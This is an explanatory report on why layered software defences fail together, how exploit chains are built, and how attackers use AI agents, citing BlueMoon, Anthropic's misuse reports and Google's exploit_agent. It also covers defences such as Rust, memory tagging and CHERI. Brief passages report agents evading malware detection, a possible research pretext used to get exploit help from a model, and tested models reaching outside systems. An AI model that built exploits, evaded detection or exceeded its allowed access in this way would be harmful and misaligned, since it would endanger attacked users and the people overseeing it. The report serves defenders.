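A layer's success rate is an average over the particular attacks and attackers it was tested against. The defences in ExploitGym removed 71% of Claude Mythos Preview's successes but all 38 successes by the four weakest models. In Hacktron's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 leaked addresses but couldn't gain read and write access outside V8's heap sandbox, while Sol Ultra could.

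These results go out of date quickly. In another comparison by Hacktron, Grok 4.5 did run its own code. Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download, got as far as a sandbox escape. The tester estimated that these two were about four months behind the leading models, so a layer that stops freely available models today may not stop those available next year.

A layer may also be missing from the path the attacker takes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing server that let a stranger on the internet gain root access. The flaw was an ordinary stack overflow, which a stack canary should have caught. But FreeBSD's build settings added canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters, and this function used an array of integers, so it had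 no canary. FreeBSD also didn't randomize the kernel's location, so the attacker didn't need an address leak.

### The independence premise

If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. This multiplication works only if the attacks that get past the first layer are no more likely than average to get past the second.

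Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable. Several teams would write separate versions of a program to the same specification, and the system would use the output that most versions agreed on. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even teams working separately should not expect their programs to fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

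Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and let μ be the average of θ over all the inputs the system receives. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs, this gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = μ² + Var(θ(X))

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Although neither coin affects the other, both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected under independence.

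The difference can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose two defences each fail on 1% of inputs overall, but fail 90% of the time on a hard 1% of inputs and about 0.1% of the time on the other 99%. Both then fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.9² ≈ 0.0081, which is about 81 times the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent.

| Number of defences | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 1% hard inputs |
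|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.81% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.73% |

The third defence achieves very little here, because nearly everything that reaches it is an input that defences of this kind handle badly.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, a single version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion, but with varying difficulty it took seventeen versions.

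*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) credits Knight and Leveson with the first large experiment on joint failures, in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used AI agents as the programmers. It ran 48 versions of a program on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed. That is 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Chance can't plausibly explain the excess, though the ratio is far below the factor of 81 in the example above, which assumes a very sharp divide between hard and easy inputs.

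*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same model to companies that use AI to write code and then to check it. If both roles use the same AI model, or models with shared training, the same problems are difficult for both, and the checker may overlook the mistakes the builder tends to make. A second AI review then adds less protection as a separate layer than its detection rate suggests.

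### When the attacker chooses the input

Two defences in a real system are usually different products rather than two versions of one program. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the formula for this case, using two intrusion detectors, A and B:

P(both miss an attack) = Q_A × Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average rates at which the detectors miss attacks. The covariance is positive if both tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each is strong where the other is weak.

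Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common, and detectors A and B fail independently within each kind. A misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second. If B has the same miss rates, the pair misses 1.64% of attacks. If B's rates are reversed, the pair misses only 0.36%. Each detector misses 10% on average in both cases, so a buyer who compares only averages can't tell which pair is better. Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing detectors separately on each kind of attack. They use the term "tailored diversity" for defences chosen so that each is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

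The comparison with software reliability is limited because Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker looks for the hard ones. In the earlier example, two defences fail together on 0.81% of random inputs. An attacker who has found the hard 1% gets past both 81% of the time, so the long-run average understates the risk. Tailored diversity protects better against this kind of attacker. If an attacker uses only the second kind of attack, the badly matched detectors miss 3.24%, while the well-matched pair still misses 0.36%.

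A deliberate attacker can also reuse a discovery. The internet's address system depends on 13 sets of root servers, spread around the world so that a fire or flood can't stop them all. Littlewood and Strigini point out that attacking all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of attacking one if the attacker must guess a different password for each, but hardly any extra effort if the attacker finds a back door in software that they all run. After a first success, an attacker may use the same hole intensively until someone closes it, so accident statistics are a poor guide to what happens next.

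One argument for still using probability is that a system's owner has to decide which defences to buy without knowing who will attack next or how, even though an attacker may know exactly what to do.

The formulas also describe defences that all check the same input, but in an exploit chain each layer receives whatever the previous step produced. The layers can still fail together if they share developers, code or a mistaken assumption. ilSoftware.it noted that all three components in XBOW's Chrome chain relied on something staying unchanged. The attacker's skill is another common factor. The Claude model that found the 21 renderer flaws listed by Kumari also found 13 sandbox escapes, so an attacker who could get through Chrome's first boundary was unusually likely to get through the next.

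### The cost of trying again

A low success rate protects a system only if attempts are expensive or limited. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An AI agent can make 100 attempts fairly cheaply. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000, or under $20 per run. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. These runs only searched for flaws, and attempting a finished chain could cost more per run.

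Retries help an attacker most when each layer can be worked on separately. Suppose a chain has three steps, each with a 2% chance of success per attempt. An attacker who has to start again after every failure needs 125,000 attempts on average, while one who can keep each solved step needs about 150. Attackers can often keep solved steps by practising on their own copy of the software, as XBOW did with its separate campaigns. Each layer then adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it, although all the steps still have to work in sequence against the victim.

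However, attempts are often not independent. A flaw may be impossible to exploit in a particular version, no matter how often the agent tries. If half of all targets can never be exploited and the other half have a 4% chance per attempt, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 49% chance of at least one success. The variation in difficulty that weakens layered defences also makes repeated attempts on one target less likely to succeed.

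Results from K-REPRO, the agent that triggers Linux flaws from their patches, fit this pattern. It triggered 56 of 100 flaws in one run, but only 64 across repeated runs. If it had been equally likely to trigger every flaw, a second run would have raised the total to about 81.

Copies of the same model also tend to repeat one another's work, so Carlini and colleagues asked each agent to focus on a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

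A failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed. If a program keeps the same memory layout after a wrong guess, the attacker can rule out that position. With 256 possible positions, the attacker is certain to find the right one within 256 guesses, compared with a chance of about 63% if the program picks a new position every time. On a live target, though, a failure may end the attack.

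Carlini and colleagues draw a related distinction between defences that make exploitation tedious and those that create a hard barrier. They expect defences that rely on tedium to become considerably weaker, because models can work through tedious steps quickly at large scale. They count randomization of the kernel's location as a hard barrier.

The Linux exploit that Anthropic published in October shows that the strength of a barrier of this kind can also depend on what happens when an attempt fails. The exploit relied on a race condition, and a lost race only made the connection fail, according to IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel*. The machine kept running, so the attacker could keep trying until the kernel leaked one of its own addresses. If each lost race had crashed the server, the flaw would have been much harder to use.

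### Who looks at the handover

Large software projects divide responsibility by component. The image decoder, the browser process and the kernel each have their own team, often in different organisations. Each team tests its own code, usually assuming that the neighbouring layers work.

Suppose the decoder team receives a report of a flaw that leaks a few memory addresses. The team gives it low priority because an attacker can't do much with addresses alone. The kernel team also gives low priority to a flaw that allows a write to memory, because an attacker must already know which address to write to. Each team's decision is reasonable, given that it relies on the other team's layer. But the attacker needs both flaws, and neither team is responsible for comparing the two reports. Severity scores such as CVSS don't reflect the combined risk unless an analyst already knows that the flaws can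 be chained.

Carlini and colleagues give several examples of how judging a flaw on its own can mislead. An automated tool reported a Linux kernel flaw as an illegal read because the tool stops at the first bad access. The kernel then used the same wrong position for a write, which is far more useful to an attacker. The researchers might also have assumed from the source code that canaries made the FreeBSD overflow unexploitable. They noticed the gap in that protection only because the model had built an exploit.

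Two bugs in OpenBSD were harmful only in combination. The network code failed to check one end of a range, which normally had no effect. The second bug was on a path that seemed unreachable, because a single number would have had to be both below one limit and above another. The missing check allowed a number so far out of range that the comparison overflowed and the number satisfied both conditions. This let a remote attacker crash the machine, and the bugs had been there for 27 years.

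One part of a system can also undo another part's defence without containing a conventional bug. Mythos Preview found a place where the Linux kernel deliberately reveals one of its addresses to ordinary programs, which defeats the randomization of the kernel's location in memory. Someone would notice the problem only by considering both features together.

These cases show how triage can go wrong but not how often it does. Security contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating 89% of the time. This suggests that the model usually rates single flaws well, but it doesn't test whether the model or the contractors would have noticed that two moderate flaws formed a severe chain.

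The handover between companies can be just as weak, and Discord's outdated copy of Chrome was not unusual. When Hacktron checked one computer in spring 2026, Slack contained Chrome 132 and Notion Chrome 144, while the V8 flaw used against Discord came from version 146. Hacktron had presented research on the same problem in 2022 and reported that nothing had changed since then. Slack and Notion did keep the process sandbox on, so an attacker would have needed three flaws instead of the two needed for Discord.

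### Defences that add attack surface

Every defence is also software, and some defences have to read untrusted data with high privileges. The FreeBSD flaw was in code that checks who is connecting to the file server. That code runs inside the kernel and handles messages from people who haven't logged in, so a memory error there is worse than almost anywhere else. The misreported Linux flaw was in a component that stores lists of addresses for firewall rules. The last link in XBOW's chain was Chrome's crash reporter.

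Cloud providers use virtual machine monitors to keep customers' programs apart. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. Such languages let programmers switch off the safety checks for operations that deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those operations. It let a customer's virtual machine write into the monitor's memory, but the model couldn't turn this into a working exploit.

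A new layer makes a system safer only if it stops more attacks than its own flaws let through. Suppose existing defences let through 1% of attacks and a new layer would stop 90% of those, leaving 0.1%. If the new layer has a flaw that lets attackers bypass everything else, and more than about 0.9% of attacks could use it, the system would have been safer without the layer. The better the existing defences are, the lower this threshold becomes. A layer that runs with few privileges is a safer addition, because a flaw in it gives an attacker less access.

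### What layers still achieve

Layers are still useful. Littlewood and Strigini stress that in the reliability experiments, systems with several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions, even though the versions' failures were strongly correlated. But it was a mistake to expect these systems to be as reliable as they would be if the versions failed independently.

Layers also force an attacker to find more flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that a single Linux flaw often gives an attacker only one forbidden ability, such as reading the kernel's memory or writing to it, and neither is much use alone when all the defences are on. Mythos Preview had to combine two, three or sometimes four flaws to gain root access from an ordinary account, which it did in nearly a dozen cases. Calif needed five flaws for its Chrome chain. Each additional flaw gives defenders another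 chance to find and fix one first.

The Linux kernel is the best test of how long such protection lasts. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it still hadn't exploited any of them remotely, which the researchers attributed to the kernel's layers of defence. An attacker with an account on the machine faced fewer obstacles. From a list of 100 known flaws, the model chose 40 promising ones and turned more than half into exploits that gained root access. However, the two exploits that the researchers describe in detail depended on a permission that most hardened machines withhold.

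Less than seven months later, Anthropic published its remote attack on Linux, which used a newer model and a particularly convenient flaw. IT-Administrator reports that the same project found other flaws in Linux's network code that allowed remote code execution.

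## From laboratory chains to real attacks

XBOW and Anthropic reported the flaws in their AI-built chains so that developers could fix them. Attackers do not publish their work, so what is known about them comes from the security companies and AI developers that catch them. Their evidence bears on three separate claims: that attackers use exploit chains, that they use AI, and that they use AI to build exploit chains. The first two do not establish the third, because a spy agency could write its phishing emails with AI and buy its exploit chain from a human specialist.

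### The BlueMoon attacks

In late August and early September 2026, several espionage groups attacked Chrome users on Windows with the same exploit kit, a ready-made package that each group could combine with its own malware. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* named the kit and describes four groups that used it. Another security company, Volexity, detected the attacks separately. Its follow-up, *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Cash and Lancaster, 2026), adds a group that lured victims to fake websites.

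The chain combined two flaws in V8 with one in the Windows kernel. The first V8 flaw was that its JIT compilers wrongly assumed the kind of data in an array would stay the same, which gave the attackers read and write access inside the heap sandbox. The second let them escape it and run their own code in the renderer. They then used the Windows flaw to raise the renderer's privileges and start a program outside Chrome's process sandbox. As ilSoftware.it's *BlueMoon* points out, no single flaw would have given the attackers what they wanted.

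Victims had to click a link in an email. Some emails came from supposed students looking for internships, and others asked American aerospace companies for price quotes. *Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects* (Kapko, 2026) describes messages that urged Asian government bodies to support an imprisoned Hong Kong activist. CISA has since added all three flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (IntelFusions, 2026).

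| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Chromium's developers receive a report of the first V8 flaw | ilSoftware.it |
| 7 August | The fix appears in Chromium's public code | Proofpoint |
| 28 August | First known attack with the kit | Proofpoint |
| 1 September | Volexity detects attacks on non-governmental organisations | CyberInsider |
| 3 September | Stable Chrome receives the fix for the first flaw | IntelFusions |
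| 3–4 September | Another group attacks through fake websites | Cash and Lancaster |
| 8 September | Stable Chrome receives the fix for the second V8 flaw, and Microsoft fixes the Windows flaw | IntelFusions |

The fake websites appeared just as the first fix was reaching users. Anyone who had installed the 3 September update should have been safe from this chain, even though the other two flaws had not yet been fixed.

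The groups had different targets and malware but almost certainly got the kit from one source. In Martin's *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (2026), Proofpoint's Mark Kelly says "there's no way that this is parallel development," because even the variable names and comments matched. Two components in the version behind the fake websites were identical to those Volexity had seen before. Proofpoint couldn't tell whether the groups shared a contractor, received the kit from the state or bought it from a commercial seller.

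The number of groups is also unclear. Proofpoint and Volexity use their own names for attackers, and their lists overlap. For example, both describe a malicious browser extension disguised as Google Gemini, under different names. Most of the groups appear to have links to China, but Proofpoint has not attributed one of its four to any country.

These attacks are strong evidence that attackers use cross-layer chains, because two companies caught the same exploit code in use against real targets. They are weaker evidence of how many people such a chain can reach. The Windows part of BlueMoon worked only on older versions, including several releases of Windows 10 and the first release of Windows 11. On a newer version, the attack would have failed at the last step even if Chrome was fully vulnerable.

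Attackers can also get in without a chain. In its review of 2025, Google found that detected attacks on browsers had fallen to historic lows, although commercial spyware companies were extending their chains to get past newer defences. Just over half of the zero-day attacks attributed to state-backed espionage groups targeted security appliances and other equipment on the edge of a network, where a single flaw may be enough. Because the browser figure covers only detected attacks, it may miss chains that leave few traces.

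### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it. Chromium has a long one because developers add a fix to its public code first, and the fix must then pass testing before it reaches the stable version of Chrome. Until then, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, a method Brumley and colleagues' system used in 2008.

The fix for the first BlueMoon flaw was public for 27 days before ordinary users could get it, and the first known attack came on day 21. Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked from the public fixes for both V8 flaws. The 2008 system, by contrast, worked from Windows updates that users could already install.

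According to ilSoftware.it, Volexity said the flaw was already an n-day in Chromium's source code but still behaved like a zero-day for people using stable Chrome. The distinction also matters for statistics such as Google's, which depend on when a patch became public, because this patch was public in the source code but had not been released as an update.

Kelly told Martin that four weeks had historically been a reasonable delay, because attackers rarely managed to turn a fix into a working exploit in that time. Google has since begun moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle, partly for this reason.

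The delay is longer for other software that contains Chromium. Microsoft Edge, Brave and Vivaldi are built on it, and each company has to add the fix to its own browser and release an update. Desktop apps with a built-in copy, such as Discord, can be much further behind, and updating Chrome doesn't fix them. By the time these programs are updated, an attacker may have the changed code, the public description of the flaw and perhaps someone else's exploit.

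Proofpoint found that the component that exploited the Windows flaw had a 2025 compilation date, which did not appear to be forged. The developer therefore seems to have put two new browser exploits in front of an existing kernel exploit. A patch gap in one piece of software can make an old exploit for another useful again.

### From disclosure to attack

Attackers can be much faster than they were with BlueMoon. In August 2026, a group attacked many servers running the print-management software PaperCut four days after two flaws in it were disclosed, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026). People install PaperCut on their own servers, so a fix protects each server only after its administrator applies it.

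Gaps of 21 days and four days don't show how fast attackers usually are. Both cases became news partly because the attackers were quick, and many flaws are never attacked. The counts also start at different points, BlueMoon's when the fix entered the public code and PaperCut's when the flaws were disclosed.

### How attackers use AI

The evidence that attackers use AI is strong and comes partly from the companies whose models they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In many of them, AI agents did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen.

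One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, changed and rebuilt the malware until that product no longer detected it. The group also took over hotel Wi-Fi systems and used them to send guests to malicious pages. Microsoft's threat team had described that method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch.

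Anthropic lists an iPhone exploit chain called DarkSword among the same group's tools, but the group's use of AI does not mean that AI built the chain. Agents could have handled the emails, servers and stolen data while the chain came from somewhere else.

Other attackers hardly needed exploits. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters started most of their intrusions with stolen passwords or access keys. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic argues that AI's effect on an attack as a whole currently matters more than its ability to write exploits.

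All the cyberattacks in Anthropic's account involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found none that used the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Attackers therefore got these results with models much less capable than the strongest ones researchers had tested. But Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers would not appear in its records. It also chose these cases because they were notable.

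Google's threat researchers reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. The 16 November 2026 edition of their *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes exploit_agent, a system they found on an exposed server. The system used several AI models to compare the code of web applications before and after security updates, work out what the updates had fixed, write exploits and run them. Mynavi News reports that the server also held data stolen from targets, and that the attackers seemed interested in French media and education websites.

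Google had not previously seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without a person involved. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google distinguishes this from an intrusion that is autonomous at every stage. Someone still had to build the system and decide which websites mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had reached outside systems, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

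John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat team, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. Automation also makes some attacks easier to detect, because the attackers' agents can produce a lot of network traffic and leave recognisable traces in code. Many AI-written exploits don't work, but defenders lose time finding that out.

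### Have attackers built chains with AI?

There is good evidence that attackers have used AI to write exploits for single flaws. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a widely used administration tool. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* explains that it relied on one logic flaw, a trust assumption written into the program. The criminals had planned to use it against many victims, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own mistakes probably interfered with the plan.

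A French-speaking hacktivist also used a single flaw, a race condition in the website software WordPress, but had more success. Anthropic says the attacker used Claude to develop and debug an exploit that created an administrator account and worked on at least four websites.

The most ambitious programme in Anthropic's account belonged to a Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha. Anthropic identified two members as university students. The group's agents reverse-engineered the software of network and security appliances, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group had working exploits for several families of appliances and tried to use them against government organisations.

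Anthropic calls the result of this process a "chain", but doesn't identify separate flaws that depended on one another. The word may refer only to the steps of one exploit. A single flaw in such an appliance often gives an attacker control, so the group may have had little reason to combine several.

The attack on PaperCut is a clearer case. It combined the login bypass and the code-loading flaw that Greene gave as an example of a pair whose danger isn't apparent from either record alone. Mynavi News reports that the attackers appear to have used a language model to develop and test their exploit and to choose targets. The chain was used in a mass attack, but it was short, it stayed within one application, and both flaws were already public. The disclosure may also have made the connection between the flaws obvious, in which case the model didn't have to discover it.

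No public case shows that attackers used AI to build a browser chain like XBOW's. The BlueMoon kit comes closest. Proofpoint found long comments in its code that listed earlier failures and what later changes must not break. One message was a request for whoever was testing the kit to send back the full log. A comment mentioned a handover document of the kind AI agents use to pass information between sessions. The code also contained several references to a Google competition for V8 exploits, which might have been a pretext to get an AI model to treat the work as legitimate research.

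Proofpoint says none of this is conclusive. Human programmers also write handover notes and ask testers for logs, and the developer may really have been preparing an entry for the competition. CyberInsider, which compares Proofpoint's and Volexity's findings, attributes the signs of AI use to Proofpoint alone.

The timing makes AI assistance plausible. A month before the first attack, Hacktron had shown that a public model could turn fixed Chrome flaws into a working exploit in three days. A state agency could easily have afforded this, since XBOW spent only about $40,000 on the model for its whole chain. But 21 days is enough time for a skilled human team, even if few had managed it before. If AI helped, it was probably with the two V8 exploits, because the Windows component seems to have existed since 2025.

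## Defences that break chains

The BlueMoon kit failed on newer versions of Windows, even when Chrome was fully vulnerable, because one link in its exploit chain no longer worked there. Defenders can break a chain by removing a whole class of flaws, making a link unreliable, reducing what an attacker can reach beyond a boundary, or shortening the time an attacker can use a flaw.

### How a few fixes remove many chains

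The earlier model had four layers (k) with 10 flaws each (n), and a one in ten chance (p) that flaws in neighbouring layers fitted together. Its formula, nᵏ × pᵏ⁻¹, gives 10 expected working chains. The formula also shows how that number changes when defenders reduce n or p.

| Change | Expected working chains |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One flaw fewer in every layer | 6.6 |
| Half the flaws in one layer | 5 |
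| Half the chance of a fit at every join | 1.25 |
| Half the flaws in every layer | 0.6 |
| Half the flaws and half the chance of a fit | 0.08 |

Halving the number of flaws everywhere removes about 94% of the chains, but only half of the single-flaw attacks. Defenders therefore gain most from fixing flaws in software where attackers need a long chain, and much less from fixing them in a network appliance where one flaw gives full control.

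If a few flaws can be used in almost any chain and the rest in none, most fixes make no difference, but fixing those few removes nearly every chain. A flaw that lets an attacker write to any address should then get attention long before one that lets them change only a single fixed byte.

### Memory-safe languages

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects ordinary code that could use an object after freeing it. The compiler also adds bounds checks where it can't prove in advance that a memory access is in bounds. Google chose to write new Android code in Rust rather than rewrite all the old code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The count is better evidence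 than the share, which can also fall when other flaws become more common.

Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and it was caught before release. Vander Stoep compares that rate, 0.2 per million lines, with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a small sample, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval would be only about 1.1 per million lines. Researchers have also had much longer to search the older code, which is a bigger problem for the comparison.

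An Android image decoder had a buffer overflow, but Android's memory allocator had put guard pages around the buffer, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of a usable write. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, which allow unchecked operations like the one behind the flaw Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor.

Adopting Rust has also saved Google work. Its developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and they roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Chromium's developers have replaced the parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON with Rust versions.

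Older systems are harder to change. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, examined a decade of bug reports from seven open-source databases and did not find the decline in memory-safety bugs seen in Android. Their counts are rough because they used a language model to sort the reports. Rewriting millions of lines of finely tuned database code is often too expensive.

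Nor does a safer language prevent logic errors, such as those in JIT compilers.

### Proofs for parsers and compilers

A verified program comes with a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that the program meets an exact description of what it should do. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research and its partners, takes a description of a binary format and generates a parser with such a proof. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) describe its use in Microsoft's Hyper-V, where parsers handle network messages from virtual machines that an attacker may control. The proof covers three things:

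- The parser never reads outside the message.
- It accepts exactly the inputs that the description allows.
- It never reads the same part of a message twice.

The last guarantee rules out double fetches, the simplest form of the mistake in XBOW's chain. But the proof can't show that the description is sensible, or that the rest of the program correctly handles every message the parser accepts. For example, a verified parser would have accepted the photograph that made Android phones restart.

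CompCert is a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, with a proof that its translation preserves meaning. If S is the source program and C the compiled one, the theorem is roughly:

If S has no undefined behaviour, then every behaviour of C is a possible behaviour of S.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested how much such a proof helps in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs without undefined behaviour, then compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

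CompCert's errors were in parts the proof did not cover. Several were in the step that first read the C code. Another arose because the proof's description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The researchers found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's optimising stages, where the other compilers had many bugs, after about six years of processor time spent on testing.

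The theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, so it would not have guaranteed that the compiler kept the null check in Linux's TUN driver. It also does not account for data left in memory, a limitation of correctness proofs in general that D'Silva and colleagues warned about.

CompCert compiles C before a program runs, so it doesn't help with a browser's JIT compilers. A 2020 project called VeRA verified one piece of Firefox's JIT, the range analysis that helps it decide which bounds checks to drop, and found a six-year-old bug. Verifying a whole JavaScript engine would be a far larger job.

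### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) makes the processor check that a pointer matches the memory it is used to access. Each 16-byte piece of memory has a 4-bit tag, and each pointer carries a tag in bits the address doesn't use. When a program requests memory, the allocator gives the memory and its pointer the same tag. If the program uses that pointer to access memory with a different tag, the processor reports an error.

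MTE has only 16 tags, so a stray access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching by luck. An attacker who could retry unnoticed would have about an even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts. But each failure normally crashes the program and leaves a record. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain that keeps crashing phones could ruin a spyware company's business by alerting victims and revealing the flaw.

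The odds hold only if the attacker can't learn the tag. A memory leak or a timing measurement may reveal it, just as a leaked address defeats ASLR. Tagging also misses errors inside a single object, because the whole object has the same tag.

The slowdown from memory tagging depends heavily on the chip. With immediate checking, Noh and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 56% on the Pixel 8's fastest core, where one test took 6.64 times as long. The average was 10% on an Ampere server chip. Apple's M5 slowed by about 2% on a different set of tests. Tags also take up about 3% of memory in Arm's reference design. A faster mode reports errors later, but an attacker may be able to act in the meantime.

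Many phones have hardware for memory tagging but don't use it. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, has used tagging across its system since October 2023. Its developers say Google never turned tagging on by default in standard Android, although an optional protection mode uses it for a few processes. The Pixel 11 has the hardware but ships with it off, according to Android Authority's *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS* (2026). The GrapheneOS developers suspect Google saved money by removing most of the circuitry that makes tagging fast.

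MiraclePtr is a software defence in Chrome against use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. It counts the protected pointers to an object and doesn't reuse the object's memory while any remain, so a stale pointer can't reach a new object. Esage found no way to break that rule. MiraclePtr protects only pointers that Chrome's developers have wrapped in a special type, and it is off in the Android renderer. Anthropic's Chrome chain still ended with a use-after-free in the browser process.

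### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a three-part system of the same name (MIE) that includes tagging. First, its allocators keep different types of object on separate pages, so an attacker can't easily replace one type with another. Second, tags protect small objects of the same type from each other. Neighbouring objects always get different tags, so a simple overflow into the next object fails every time rather than 15 times in 16. Third, MIE keeps the tags secret, including from attacks that measure how the processor guesses ahead.

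MIE is always on in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, where it protects the kernel and more than 70 processes. Attackers normally replace a patched memory flaw with another that yields a similar primitive. Apple's own attack team couldn't rebuild real spyware chains on protected devices, even by substituting new flaws in this way. Apple found that MIE blocked so many steps that attackers would have to start again with entirely new flaws.

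That test covered attacks Apple already knew about. In May 2026 Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt a Mac's kernel memory despite MIE. It gave an ordinary user of an M5 Mac full control of the machine. Calif's researchers found the flaws on 25 April with help from Mythos Preview and had a working exploit by 1 May.

Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* explains that one flaw revealed leftover kernel memory and the other was a type confusion. Tags are good at catching accesses outside an object or to freed memory, but neither flaw begins with such an access. The exploit changed only data. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they were familiar kinds of bugs, but that getting past MIE took human expertise. Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6.

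Calif's result shows that memory corruption can still be exploited on a machine protected by MIE. It is weaker evidence about iPhones, because the attacker already had an account on the machine and a remote attack would need earlier links. The six days may not be typical either, since Calif considers this pair of flaws especially powerful, though not unique. Still, Apple spent five years on MIE, and specialists with a good model got past it less than a week after finding suitable flaws.

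### CHERI

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with "capabilities". A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it may access and a list of permitted uses. A hidden bit shows whether the capability is genuine. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit, and the program can no longer use the capability to access memory. Programs can make new capabilities only by narrowing existing ones, so an attacker can't turn access to one buffer into access to all memory just by changing a number.

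CHERI always blocks an out-of-bounds access, whereas memory tagging may let one through if the tags happen to match. Blocking uses of freed memory requires an extra step that finds and revokes old capabilities. A capability normally covers a whole object, so an overflow from one field into the next may still succeed.

Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers, so fewer fit in the processor's fast memory. In tests by Meignan--Masson and colleagues, databases ran 20–60% slower with CHERI and about 10% slower with tagging. The databases also took much more work to adapt to CHERI. The tests used Morello, an experimental Arm chip, so a commercial design might perform differently. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, say CHERI's effect on speed remains understudied because researchers lacked a sufficiently detailed simulator, so the team built one.

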